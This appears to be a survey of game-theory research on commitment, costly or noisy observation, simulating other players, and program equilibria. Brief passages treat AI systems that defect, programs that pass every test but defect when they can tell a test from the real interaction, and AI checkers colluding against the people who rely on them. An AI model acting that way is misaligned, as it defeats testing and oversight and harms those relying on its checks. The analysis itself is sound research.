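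In the earlier example, the price is 20 minus total output. Maggi proved that if the follower's estimate of the leader's output is never off by more than 0.1, the leader still produces 6.67 in any pure Nash equilibrium. If she expected him to produce 10, she would reply with 5 to every estimate between 9.9 and 10.1. He could then cut his output to 9.99. Her estimate would fall below 9.9 only if the error were close to 0.1, which is very unlikely because the probability of an error falls to zero as its size approaches 0.1. Her reply would therefore hardly change, and he would gain about 0.05.

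But the pure equilibrium at 6.67 relies on the follower replying unreasonably if the leader deviates. If he produced 10 instead, she would see an estimate close to 10, and to deter him she would have to choose an output that makes no sense against any quantity consistent with that estimate. Sequential equilibrium rules this out because it requires sensible behaviour even after unexpected events. When he produces 10, her estimate falls between 9.9 and 10.1, so she knows that he produced between 9.8 and 10.2, and her best reply lies between 4.9 and 5.1. He therefore earns a profit of at least 49 by producing 10, compared with 44.4 if both produce 6.67.

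Greinecker and colleagues prove that when the possible errors are small enough, the leader earns almost the full Stackelberg payoff in every sequential equilibrium. Together with Maggi's result, this means that no sequential equilibrium is pure. They also prove that a sequential equilibrium exists, using a new definition because the usual one does not cover games with a continuum of actions. Their result does not settle the dispute over Bagwell's original game. In that game, every report is possible after every action, so no report is unexpected and the stricter concept rules out no equilibria.

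### When the follower chooses how closely to watch

In a contest, such as a lawsuit or an election, each side spends effort to raise its chance of winning a prize. Pelosse, in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second side pay for a more precise signal of the first side's effort. If the leader's effort is predictable, the follower has no reason to pay for confirmation of what she already knows, so the pure equilibria are again those of the simultaneous contest. (In *The Fragility of Commitment*, a small cost of looking removes the value of commitment in many standard games.)

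Pelosse finds that a leader who is more likely to win the simultaneous contest can randomise his effort and, in the resulting equilibrium, earn even more than he would if the follower saw his effort perfectly. This result depends largely on how Pelosse models noise. With some probability, the follower sees the true effort, and otherwise she sees a random draw from the leader's own mixed strategy. False signals therefore look like true ones, and their distribution changes whenever the leader changes his strategy. In Huck and Müller's game, where the error rate is the same whatever the leader does, noise only lowers his payoff.

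### How much a leader would choose to show

If the leader in that game could publicly set the error before play, he would set it to zero. In the mixed equilibrium that favours him, he expects

4.80 − 1.60ε/(1 − 2ε),

which falls as the error grows, and the other equilibria pay him less. The follower wants the opposite. She earns 2.40 when she sees his output perfectly and 4.80 when both produce normal, so she would choose any error above 25 per cent, like the bargainers who learned not to look at their partner's demand.

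A leader needs reliable reports more than detailed ones. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies a mediator who tells the follower, without error, which group of actions contains the leader's choice. Suppose the mediator in the first example reveals only whether the leader's output is at least 10. If it is, the follower infers that it is exactly 10, because the leader would rather produce less and so chooses the lowest output that qualifies. She then produces 5, and he earns 50. He would also earn 50 if the mediator revealed his exact output, and no way of grouping his actions would earn him more.

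Grouping the leader's outputs badly can leave him worse off than if the follower saw nothing. In an example from Bizzotto and colleagues, two firms have costs per unit that fall with output. The leader earns 0.40 if the follower sees his output and 0.12 if she does not. Suppose the mediator reveals only whether his output is above 1/8 but no more than 1/3. In one equilibrium, the follower assumes that any output outside this range is 1/8 and produces a large amount. Against that much output, the leader would like to produce about 0.23, but this lies inside the range. Of the outputs outside it, 1/8 is his best choice, so her belief is reasonable. He therefore produces 1/3, the most he can without provoking this response, and earns 0.08. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that if the mediator instead divides the possible outputs into unbroken ranges that do not overlap, the leader always earns at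 least as much as in his worst equilibrium with simultaneous moves.

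## Paying to observe what the opponent has chosen

In Huck and Müller's game, the follower gets a free report of the leader's output, but the report is sometimes wrong. Now suppose the report is always right but costs the follower k marks, and the leader cannot see whether she has bought it. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, showed that any positive cost removes the leader's advantage if nobody randomises. If the leader always produced high output, the follower would know this without the report, so she would not buy it. The leader would then gain by switching to normal output, just as with Bagwell's free but noisy reports. In the only pure equilibrium, both produce normal output and the follower never buys the report.

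Várdy also found a mixed equilibrium in which the leader keeps his whole advantage, provided that looking is cheap enough. Suppose the follower produces low output unless she has looked and seen normal output. Looking then helps her only when the leader has produced normal output, and it gains her 1.60 each time. If he does this with probability m, looking is worth 1.60m on average. She is willing to look in some games and not in others only if this equals the cost:

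1.60m = k.

If looking costs her 0.16, the leader must therefore produce normal output in 10 games out of 100. High output always earns him 4.80, and normal output earns him 3.20 if she looks and 6.40 if she does not, so he is willing to produce either if she looks half the time. He then averages 4.80, as much as if she always saw his output for free. With free reports that are wrong 10 per cent of the time, he averages only 4.60, because he sometimes loses the benefit of high output when a report is false.

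This equilibrium exists only if looking costs no more than 0.80, which is the most the follower can gain from it on average. She gains that much when the leader's two outputs are equally likely. At lower costs there is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader usually produces normal output and earns only 3.20.

The follower can pay a price k to see exactly what the leader has chosen, but will not do so unless the leader takes each action with a probability of at least k/1.60. This minimum probability shrinks to zero as looking becomes free.

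### When the follower does not decide whether to look

The leader has to give the follower a reason to look because she can choose not to. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) also considers a follower who sees the leader's action by chance, with a probability that the leader knows. In that case, a leader in Huck and Müller's game who expects her to see his output more than half the time can produce high output every time, without having to give her a reason to look.

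In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, the leader always takes the leadership action if the follower sees it at least 75 per cent of the time, and never does if she sees it less than 67 per cent of the time. Between these levels he randomises, and the follower's payoff averages 3.33 when she sees his action and 2.67 when she does not.

They argue that commitment usually keeps some value in practice, because people are never entirely sure of each other's preferences, beliefs or rationality. But this doubt must be large enough to justify the cost of looking. Suppose again that some leaders cannot produce high output. If looking costs 0.16 and more than 10 per cent of leaders are of this kind, the follower always looks, and all the other leaders can choose high output with certainty. If only 2 per cent are of this kind, checking for them is worth about 0.03, less than the cost of looking, so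 the other leaders must still randomise.

### Markets, contests and tournaments

A leader choosing between two outputs can be indifferent between them, but a leader who can choose any output often has a single best one. Suppose the follower looks half the time in the market where the price is 20 minus total output. The leader's best output is then 8, which the follower can work out without looking, and her best reply is 6. However often she looks, his expected profit has a single peak, so she can predict his output and has no reason to pay to look. Both therefore produce 6.67, as if they had moved at the same time, even if looking costs almost nothing. Morgan and Várdy (2013) show that the same happens when firms with different products compete on price.

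*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies players who compete for a prize. Suppose two companies, A and B, lobby for a licence worth 120 to A and 80 to B. A spends first, and each company's chance of winning the licence equals its share of their total spending.

| | A spends | B spends | A's chance | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
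|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B sees A's spending for free | 45 | 15 | 75% | 45 | 5 |
| B must pay to see it | 28.8 | 19.2 | 60% | 43.2 | 12.8 |

When B can see A's spending for free, A spends heavily to discourage B. If B has to pay anything to look, B never looks, and both companies spend what they would if they moved at the same time. A would like to be unpredictable enough to make B look, but one level of spending is always best for A, so B would not believe a threat to randomise.

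Pelosse lets the leader delegate the choice of effort to a trusted third party, who picks at random. Delegating solves the problem in this model because it also changes the false signals that the follower receives. Without that change, if the follower could not tell whether the leader had delegated, the leader would still prefer to choose the best effort himself.

Morgan and Várdy get the same result when the companies choose when to spend and each can see for free whether the other has spent, but not how much. Earlier economists had argued that the weaker contestant would choose to move first and the stronger one second. If finding out how much the other has spent costs anything, the order makes no difference, which supports the older practice of modelling contests as if everyone moved at once.

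Tournaments work differently. In a long-jump competition, the second jumper may know exactly how hard the first will try but not how far he will jump, because the distance also depends on luck. If she can pay a small amount to learn the distance, she always does, and the first jumper keeps the whole advantage of going first. He does not have to randomise because luck already makes his distance unpredictable. A faulty tape measure would not have the same effect, because it would not change the distance she has to beat.

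In 2004, Morgan and Várdy also tested costly observation in an experiment. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders kept their advantage when the cost of looking was low and lost it when the cost was high. This fits the mixed equilibrium, which disappears above a certain cost. It also fits a simpler explanation, that leaders make mistakes and followers think checking is worth a small cost. Morgan and Várdy's 2013 paper shows that commitment regains its value in models where players choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best.

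### Simulating an artificial agent

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) applies the same reasoning to software whose code another player can run in advance. In its main example, Alice is considering whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to defect, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. If she walks out, both get nothing. Without simulation, Bobble defects too often for Alice to trust it, so she walks out.

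Bobble then shares part of the system's code, and Alice can pay a cost c to have a programmer simulate the system and learn what it will do. The system cannot tell whether it is being simulated, or at least cannot change its behavior in response. If Alice has the system simulated, she trusts it only if it is going to cooperate.

Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. If Alice trusts blindly, she expects 25(1 − d) − 100d. If she simulates, she expects 25(1 − d) − c, because she avoids the loss of 100. The value of simulating is therefore 100d, and she is indifferent when

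100d = c.

If simulating costs 7, Bobble must defect 7 per cent of the time. If it defected less often, the other player would never simulate, and Bobble would then gain by always defecting.

Bobble must also be indifferent. Cooperating always earns it 25, and defecting earns it 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she simulates with probability s, the two are equal when

150(1 − s) = 25,

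so s = 5/6. She trusts blindly the rest of the time. Alice's expected gain is 16.25 and Bobble's is 25, whereas both get nothing if she walks out.

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's expected gain | Bobble's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 5/6 | 24.88 | 25 |

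As the cost of simulation falls towards zero, so does Bobble's rate of defection, but Alice does not simulate any more often. She has to simulate often enough to deter Bobble, whose temptation to defect does not depend on her cost. If simulating costs more than 20, Bobble would have to defect more than 20 per cent of the time for it to be worthwhile to Alice. At that rate, she would rather walk out than trust Bobble without simulating, so this equilibrium disappears.

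Cheap simulation does not guarantee cooperation, because there is still an equilibrium in which Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks out without simulating. At a simulation cost of 7, this requires Bobble to defect at least 72 per cent of the time, which makes the chance of finding a cooperative system too low to justify the cost. Alice would always simulate only if someone paid her to, and Bobble would then always cooperate. Such a subsidy is hard to arrange, since she could take the money and simulate carelessly. She also has to be sure that the system she simulates is the one that will manage her money.

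### When simulation helps and when it hurts

For any two-player game, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer define the value of simulating as the difference between what the simulator could earn by replying to each action separately and what she could earn with a single reply to all of them. If the other player takes action b with probability π(b), and u(a, b) is her payoff from replying with a, this is

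Σ π(b) max u(a, b) − max Σ π(b) u(a, b),

where she chooses the a that gives each maximum. The value is zero if one reply is best against everything the other player might do. If she simulates sometimes but not always, it must equal the cost. An equilibrium of the game without simulation survives if the value of simulating in it is no greater than the cost, so every pure equilibrium survives unless simulation is subsidised.

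The constant rate of simulation in Alice's case is also typical. A small change in the cost of simulation does not affect the simulator's strategy but shifts the other player's probabilities in proportion, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can change abruptly.

Simulation can benefit both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is that one of them cannot be trusted. More exactly, suppose both would do better if that player could publicly commit to an action than in any equilibrium of the original game. Then, if simulation costs little enough, the game with simulation has an equilibrium in which both do better. The proof assumes that when the simulator has several best replies to an action, they all give the other player the same payoff.

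In zero-sum games, only the observer can gain. Suppose the loser of Matching Pennies pays the winner 1, and the player who wins when the faces match can pay 0.5 to see the other's coin before choosing. He always looks and makes a net profit of 0.5. The other player loses 1 whichever face he shows, so he has no reason to stop randomising. Because the observer always looks, the value of looking can exceed its cost, but it can't be lower, so the other player must show each face at least a quarter of the time.

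The ability to simulate can also harm the simulator. In the next game, her payoff comes first.

| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always does better by choosing left, so she chooses down and gets 2. If she can simulate him to see his choice, at a cost of 0.2, there is a second equilibrium. He chooses right 90 per cent of the time, and she simulates half the time and otherwise chooses up. When she simulates, she responds to his choice, so he is in effect moving first. In this equilibrium she averages 0.9 instead of 2, and he gets 2 instead of 1.

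Being able to observe the opponent's choice hurts both players if their cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second will protect the profits with a four-letter password. The first could steal the money by guessing it, but a wrong guess would send him to jail, so he does not try. But if he can cheaply simulate the second person's choice of password, he steals the money. The second person expects this and refuses to start the business.

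Sometimes Alice and Bobble both do best when simulation is moderately expensive. Suppose that simulating Bobble's system also lets Alice copy a trade secret, which is worth 5 to her and costs Bobble 30. Suppose also that Bobble has to pay an additional fine of 100 if she catches the system defecting.

- If simulating costs less than 5, Alice does it for the secret alone whenever she is sure that Bobble will take part. Bobble would then lose 5 by cooperating and more by defecting, so it cannot make a profit.
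- If simulating costs 7, Bobble defects 2 per cent of the time and Alice simulates half the time. She expects to gain 22.5, and Bobble 10.
- If simulating costs more than 25, she never does it, and she walks out because she cannot trust Bobble.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it is computationally hard to determine whether simulation will help in an arbitrary game. For almost all payoffs, however, a computer can quickly find every equilibrium if simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount.

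### When the random draw stays hidden

Alice learned exactly what Bobble's system would do. But a system might choose its action with a random number that she cannot predict, and a simulation would then reveal only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. In the paper's trust game, Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and Bob each gain 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100.

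Simulation no longer helps in this game. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that defects 1 per cent of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep raising the defection rate until the robot cooperates only five times in six, at which point Alice gains nothing on average by trusting it. Simulating that robot would cost her more than she could gain from it, so she does not simulate. Without simulation, Bob does best to send a robot that always defects, and Alice walks out.

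Alice can avoid this outcome if she has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially. Both then gain 10 if it cooperates, while she loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2 per cent of the time. Bob would rather have her full trust, so he has a reason to keep the robot at least that reliable.

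If simulating costs 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends this fairly reliable robot 92 per cent of the time and one that always defects 8 per cent of the time. Alice simulates 31 per cent of the time, and fully trusts the robot if it is the first kind and walks away if it is the second. The rest of the time she trusts partially without simulating. She expects to gain about 3.4, and Bob about 17.2.

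Simulation is worth paying for only because Alice is uncertain which robot Bob sent. Simulating saves her 25 if he sent the one that always defects, so it is worth exactly its cost of 2 when the probability that he did so is 0.08 (25 × 0.08 = 2). The fairly reliable robot also defects 11.8 per cent of the time, but simulating doesn't help Alice avoid those defections, because she cannot learn in advance when they will happen.

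Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation of this kind never helps if the robot sees Alice's move before acting. It can help if Alice can vary her level of trust, or if the players need both to trust each other and to coordinate. It also works better than exact prediction when privacy matters. If the second business partner's password comes from a hidden random draw, a simulation shows only that the password is random, so the business can go ahead.

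### Noise in the signal and noise in behaviour

A less accurate report does not reduce the need for the observed player to be unpredictable. Suppose that the follower in Huck and Müller's game pays k for a report that is wrong with probability ε. Acting on it gains her 1.60 when it correctly shows normal output and loses her 1.60 when it wrongly does so. If the leader produces normal output with probability m, the report is worth 1.60(m − ε), so she is willing to pay for it only if

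m ≥ ε + k/1.60.

With a 10 per cent error and a cost of 0.16, he must produce normal output at least 20 per cent of the time, instead of 10 per cent with an exact report. His behaviour must be less predictable when the report is noisy.

However, a noisy signal can replace randomness in the observer's decision to look. In *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), a player who spies on an opponent chooses how noisy a device to buy. For example, suppose that in Alice and Bobble's original game, Alice can buy a test that detects a defecting system with probability a and never flags a cooperative one. The test costs 7a², so a perfect one still costs 7.

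Bobble is still indifferent when its chance of detection is 5/6. Alice no longer has to randomise to achieve this, because she can always buy a test that detects five in six defecting systems. For this to be her best choice, the marginal value of accuracy, 100d, must equal its marginal cost, 14a. With a = 5/6, Bobble must therefore defect 11.7 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when only a perfect test is for sale.

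Alice's expected gain falls from 16.25 to about 15.3, even though the new tests cost less than the perfect one. Because she can now save money by checking less carefully, she will check carefully only if defection is more likely, so there is more defection in equilibrium. The test's total value is now about twice its price, and value equals cost only for the last bit of accuracy she buys.

### Arms built in secret

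In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori argued that states arming in secret have to keep each other uncertain about their forces, and that this uncertainty creates a risk of war. In their model, two states arm and then bargain, but an example in which only one of them arms shows why this happens.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The first can secretly arm at a cost of 12. The second then offers the first a share, and they fight if the first refuses. War costs each side 10. The first state expects to win 50 in a war if armed and 20 if unarmed, so it accepts any offer of at least 40 if armed and at least 10 if unarmed.

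If the first state were certain to arm, the second would offer 40, and the first could then save 12 by secretly not arming. If the first state were certain not to arm, the second would offer only 10, and the first would gain 18 by arming. The first state must therefore randomise, and in equilibrium it arms with probability 0.6, while the second offers 40 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. War breaks out when an armed state receives the low offer, which happens 24 per cent of the time. Neither side has private information about its resolve or costs at the start, so the uncertainty comes entirely from the choice to arm.

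The second state can now pay 3 for a spy who reports accurately whether the first is armed. It would offer 40 without a spy, so the spy saves it 30 whenever the first state is unarmed. The expected saving equals the spy's price if the first state is unarmed 10 per cent of the time. The second state spies 40 per cent of the time, which leaves the first indifferent between arming and not arming. War never occurs, because the second state makes the low offer only when it knows that the first is unarmed.

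However, neither state is better off on average. The first still expects 28 and the second 60, because they spend what they save by avoiding war on more weapons and on the spy. The first state also remains unpredictable, since otherwise no one would pay for the spy, but its unpredictability no longer causes war.

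## Letting opponents read one's strategy

A spy or a simulation shows one player what another has chosen. A player can also reveal a whole strategy, including how he would respond to others' strategies. Shops do something like this when they promise to match competitors' lower prices. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, whatever the others do. A seller who cut her price would win no customers, because her rivals' prices would fall automatically.

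### A program that cooperates with its copy

The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and earn 1, although both would earn 3 by cooperating.

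In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before picking an action. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, both cooperate and earn 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

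The method works in any game. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs can respond with whatever actions hurt him most. Programs can therefore sustain any average payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what he could secure against such punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each can secure 1. There is an equilibrium in which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time, giving them average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and the theory does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

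Players who want to cooperate must also submit exactly the same text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds an irrelevant comment to the code, both programs defect.

### Programs that check behaviour

A more robust program could simulate the other one and copy what it does. But if two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating without running a simulation with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating the other program and copying the result. Eventually, one program in the chain of simulations cooperates without simulating another, and all the others copy it. If ε is 0.05, this takes 19 nested simulations on average.

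This equilibrium needs some randomness, and any ε above zero is enough to end the chain. But ε can be at most one third for the payoffs above. Above that limit, an opponent gains by defecting occasionally, because too much of the program's cooperation doesn't depend on what she does.

ε does have a minimum if three players use the method in its simplest form. Each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the process is certain to end only if ε is at least one half. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) found a way to make simulating programs halt with more than two players.

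A program can also search for a proof that the other will cooperate, and defect if it finds none. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If one can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. A proof of cooperation short enough for the programs to find would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists.

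Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when this cautious program meets a trusting one, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. The cautious program never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects. The trusting program cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

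### What players can see of each other's strategies

Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, showed that players cannot both see each other's strategies perfectly and be free to respond in any way they like. If they could, any list of all their possible strategies would be incomplete. It would leave out the strategy that, against each strategy on the list, does the opposite of what that strategy does against itself, and so differs from every one of them.

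Tennenholtz avoids the contradiction by admitting only certain computer programs, while Wärneryd admits every strategy but limits what players see. In one of Wärneryd's examples, strategies are divided into two classes, and each player learns only which class the other's strategy belongs to. The first class contains the strategies that cooperate with members of that class. In one equilibrium, both players cooperate with the first class and defect against the second. If players may use any rule, they can't see each other's strategies in full detail, but one yes-or-no fact about how an opponent treats cooperators is enough for cooperation.

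### When a planned defection may go unnoticed

People cannot read each other's strategies word for word, but they sometimes give away their intentions. Suppose both players plan to cooperate unless they detect that the other plans to defect, which they do with probability α. Let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, and P the payoff from mutual defection. A player who plans to defect expects αP + (1 − α)T. Cooperation is an equilibrium if this is no more than R, which requires

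α ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the players must detect at least half of all planned defections, so their detection can't be too noisy. The gold prospector's survey, by contrast, had to be noisy enough, or the investor in his claim would not pay.

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) describe two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a firm r, and being sued costs it p. Each firm first discusses the decision with its board, and the other firm may learn of a plan to sue and sue in return. Neither sues if the probability of a leak is greater than r/p. If suing earns 1 and being sued costs 10, a leak probability above 10 per cent deters both firms.

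Halpern and Pass call such players *translucent*. Their theory depends on what a player believes would happen if he changed his plan, and he may be wrong. If players can hold any such beliefs, a strategy is irrational only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst. Cooperation can yield 3 and defection can yield as little as 1, so both are rational, and the theory allows cooperation but doesn't predict it.

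*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses this idea to explain why many people cooperate with anonymous strangers in experiments. Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives his partner b. He thinks that his partner will cooperate with probability β, but that if he plans to defect, she will detect this with probability α and defect too. He does best to cooperate if αβb > c. This fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost is smaller, but simple concern for the partner would also explain that finding.

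In these experiments, partners play over computers and cannot see each other, so the true α is zero. Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring their beliefs from everyday life, and they cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can catch them.

### False alarms and misreadings

A player may also wrongly suspect a partner who means well. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, study players who commit to *codes of conduct*, rules for how everyone should respond to signals about the others' intentions. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player receives a warning with probability q if the other follows a different code, and with probability p if both follow the same one.

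If both cooperate unless warned, each averages 5 − 4p. Someone who always defects averages 6 − 5q. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5.

If the signal is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, cooperation survives an error rate of up to 4/9.

Repetition greatly reduces how accurately players need to detect a different code. Suppose there are no false alarms, and the code tells players to stop cooperating for good after a warning or a defection. The most tempting plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 1 but risks losing the benefits of cooperation in all earlier rounds. With n ≥ 2 rounds, players need to detect a different code with a probability of only 1/(4n + 2), or about 2.4 per cent for ten rounds. Block and Levine, in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, extend the theory to groups in which only some players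 receive useful signals and must pass them on.

A cooperator can lose a lot if others misread its strategy. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each strategy is a short text in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally or takes it all. A language model reads both players' texts and works out which choice the dictator's text implies. A player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as the dictator gives up by sharing. A cooperator therefore loses about five times as much when its strategy is mistaken for a selfish one as when it shares with the wrong player.

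Glass ran a tournament of nine strategies, in which each also played against itself. The winner shared with exactly those strategies that would share with it, which were eight of the nine. The strategy that always took came last, because only one strategy shared with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and five strategies shared with it. Some strategies took from it because it did not respond to others' behaviour, and one took from it to punish it for helping selfish players. The ranking depends on which strategies entered, but it shows the risk of letting every opponent see that one will cooperate unconditionally.

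### Partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues use a *transparency map* to describe the range from full secrecy to full transparency. For each program a player might submit, the map gives the belief about that program that the opponent's program receives. This belief assigns a probability to every possible program. Under full transparency, it assigns probability 1 to the submitted program. Under full secrecy, it is the same whatever the player submits.

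A player has *undetectable deviations* if he can always change what his program does without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, for every program he might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action when it receives that belief. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

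To see why, suppose a player's action in a program equilibrium is not his best reply to the opponent's action. He could gain by submitting a program that looks the same but plays the best reply, because the opponent's program would receive the same belief and act as before. Conversely, any pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium if each player submits a program that always plays his equilibrium action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is therefore mutual defection.

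Such deviations can be hard to rule out. If opponents see only how a player's program behaves on test inputs, the player can submit one that passes every test and defects in other situations. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters this only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. Showing opponents source code has the same weakness unless they can verify that this is the code that will run.

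Duclaux and colleagues also simulated eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Each program assigns a probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency, and cooperates if that probability is at least its *caution level*.

When signals are based on how programs behave and the caution level is 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reaches it. Such an equilibrium requires a transparency of only 0.14 at a caution level of 0.5, but full transparency at a caution level of 1.

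These thresholds depend on the eight programs and on how one treats a few pairings that involve an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If one treats those pairings the opposite way, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. The simulations also show why one might want less transparency when AI agents are supposed to check each other's work, since cooperation between them may be collusion against the people who rely on the checks.

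### Would players choose to be readable?

The models so far fix how much players can see. Suppose instead that each player first chooses how readable to be. Let α₁ be the probability that the second player detects a defection planned by the first, and α₂ the probability that the first detects one planned by the second. The players set these probabilities publicly, with no direct effect on their payoffs, and then play the first Prisoner's Dilemma above.

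If α₁ is below one half, the first player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The second expects this and defects as well, so both earn 1. The same happens if α₂ is below one half. If α₁ and α₂ are both at least one half, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If the players cooperate whenever they can do so in equilibrium, each player's payoff is as follows.

| | α₂ at least ½ | α₂ below ½ |
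|---|---|---|
| α₁ at least ½ | 3 | 1 |
| α₁ below ½ | 1 | 1 |

A player never loses by letting his opponent read his strategy at least half the time, and he gains if the opponent does the same. Neither player gains by being readable alone, so there is also an equilibrium in which both stay hidden. If each unit of readability lowers a player's payoff by k, the players choose to be readable either exactly half the time or never. The cooperative equilibrium survives as long as k is at most 4, because each player then gives up at most 2 to gain 2.

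This works only if players can see each other's choice of α. If they chose it secretly, each could set his own to zero and earn 5 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, so both would defect. But suppose players are fully readable unless they give up h points of their payoff to hide their plans. Defecting in secret against a cooperator then earns 5 − h, so cooperation is possible if h is at least 2. Block and Levine cite a similar result by Bachi and colleagues, who found that deception can make more outcomes possible in equilibrium when it reduces the deceiver's payoff.

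### Revealing a fact on conditions

Players may also have private information that would help them cooperate but that an opponent could misuse. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries that dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by going to war. Country B has a strong army with probability 0.2, in which case it wins a war 70 per cent of the time and accepts no less than 60. If its army is weak, it wins 30 per cent of the time and accepts 20. Country A does not know whether B's army is strong, so it does best to offer 20, which leads to war whenever B is strong.

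B could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also discover which of two sites is its weak point. A surprise attack on the weak site would raise A's payoff by 10 and lower B's by 30, while an attack on the other site would lower A's by 20. A therefore does not launch a surprise attack without inspecting. If a strong B admitted the inspectors, A would offer 60 and then attack, which would leave B with 30. A strong B gets 60 on average from a war, so it refuses the inspection.

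Now suppose both countries can use devices that make binding commitments and read each other. B's device admits the inspectors only if A's device rules out an attack and offers 65 to B if B is strong. A strong B then gets 65 instead of 60, and A keeps 35 instead of the 20 it would expect from war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible payoffs, including efficient ones, that give each player, whatever his private information, at least what he could secure if the others punished him and told him nothing. The punishment depends on withholding information, so unconditional disclosure can achieve less. As with Tennenholtz's programs, the players still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

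### Revealing some future moves

A player can also benefit from revealing only part of his strategy. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a cautious player, A, who always chooses the move with the highest guaranteed payoff. In their first example, A goes left or right, and B then picks one of two outcomes. A gets 0 or 2 on the left and 1 or 3 on the right, so A goes right. B then picks the outcome that is better for B, which gives 3 to A and 2 to B.

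Suppose B commits in advance that, if A goes left, B will pick the outcome that gives A 2. Going left now guarantees A 2, while going right guarantees only 1, so A goes left and B gets 3. B's truthful disclosure raises A's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers A's actual payoff from 3 to 2.

If each player moves n times and always has two options, B needs at most n disclosures to bring about any outcome this method can reach. With ten moves each, ten disclosures are enough in a game with more than a million outcomes. But in one example, B can bring about only four of the 16 outcomes. The method also relies on A ignoring B's interests. If A had considered what B would want to do on the right, A would have expected 3 there and ignored the disclosure.

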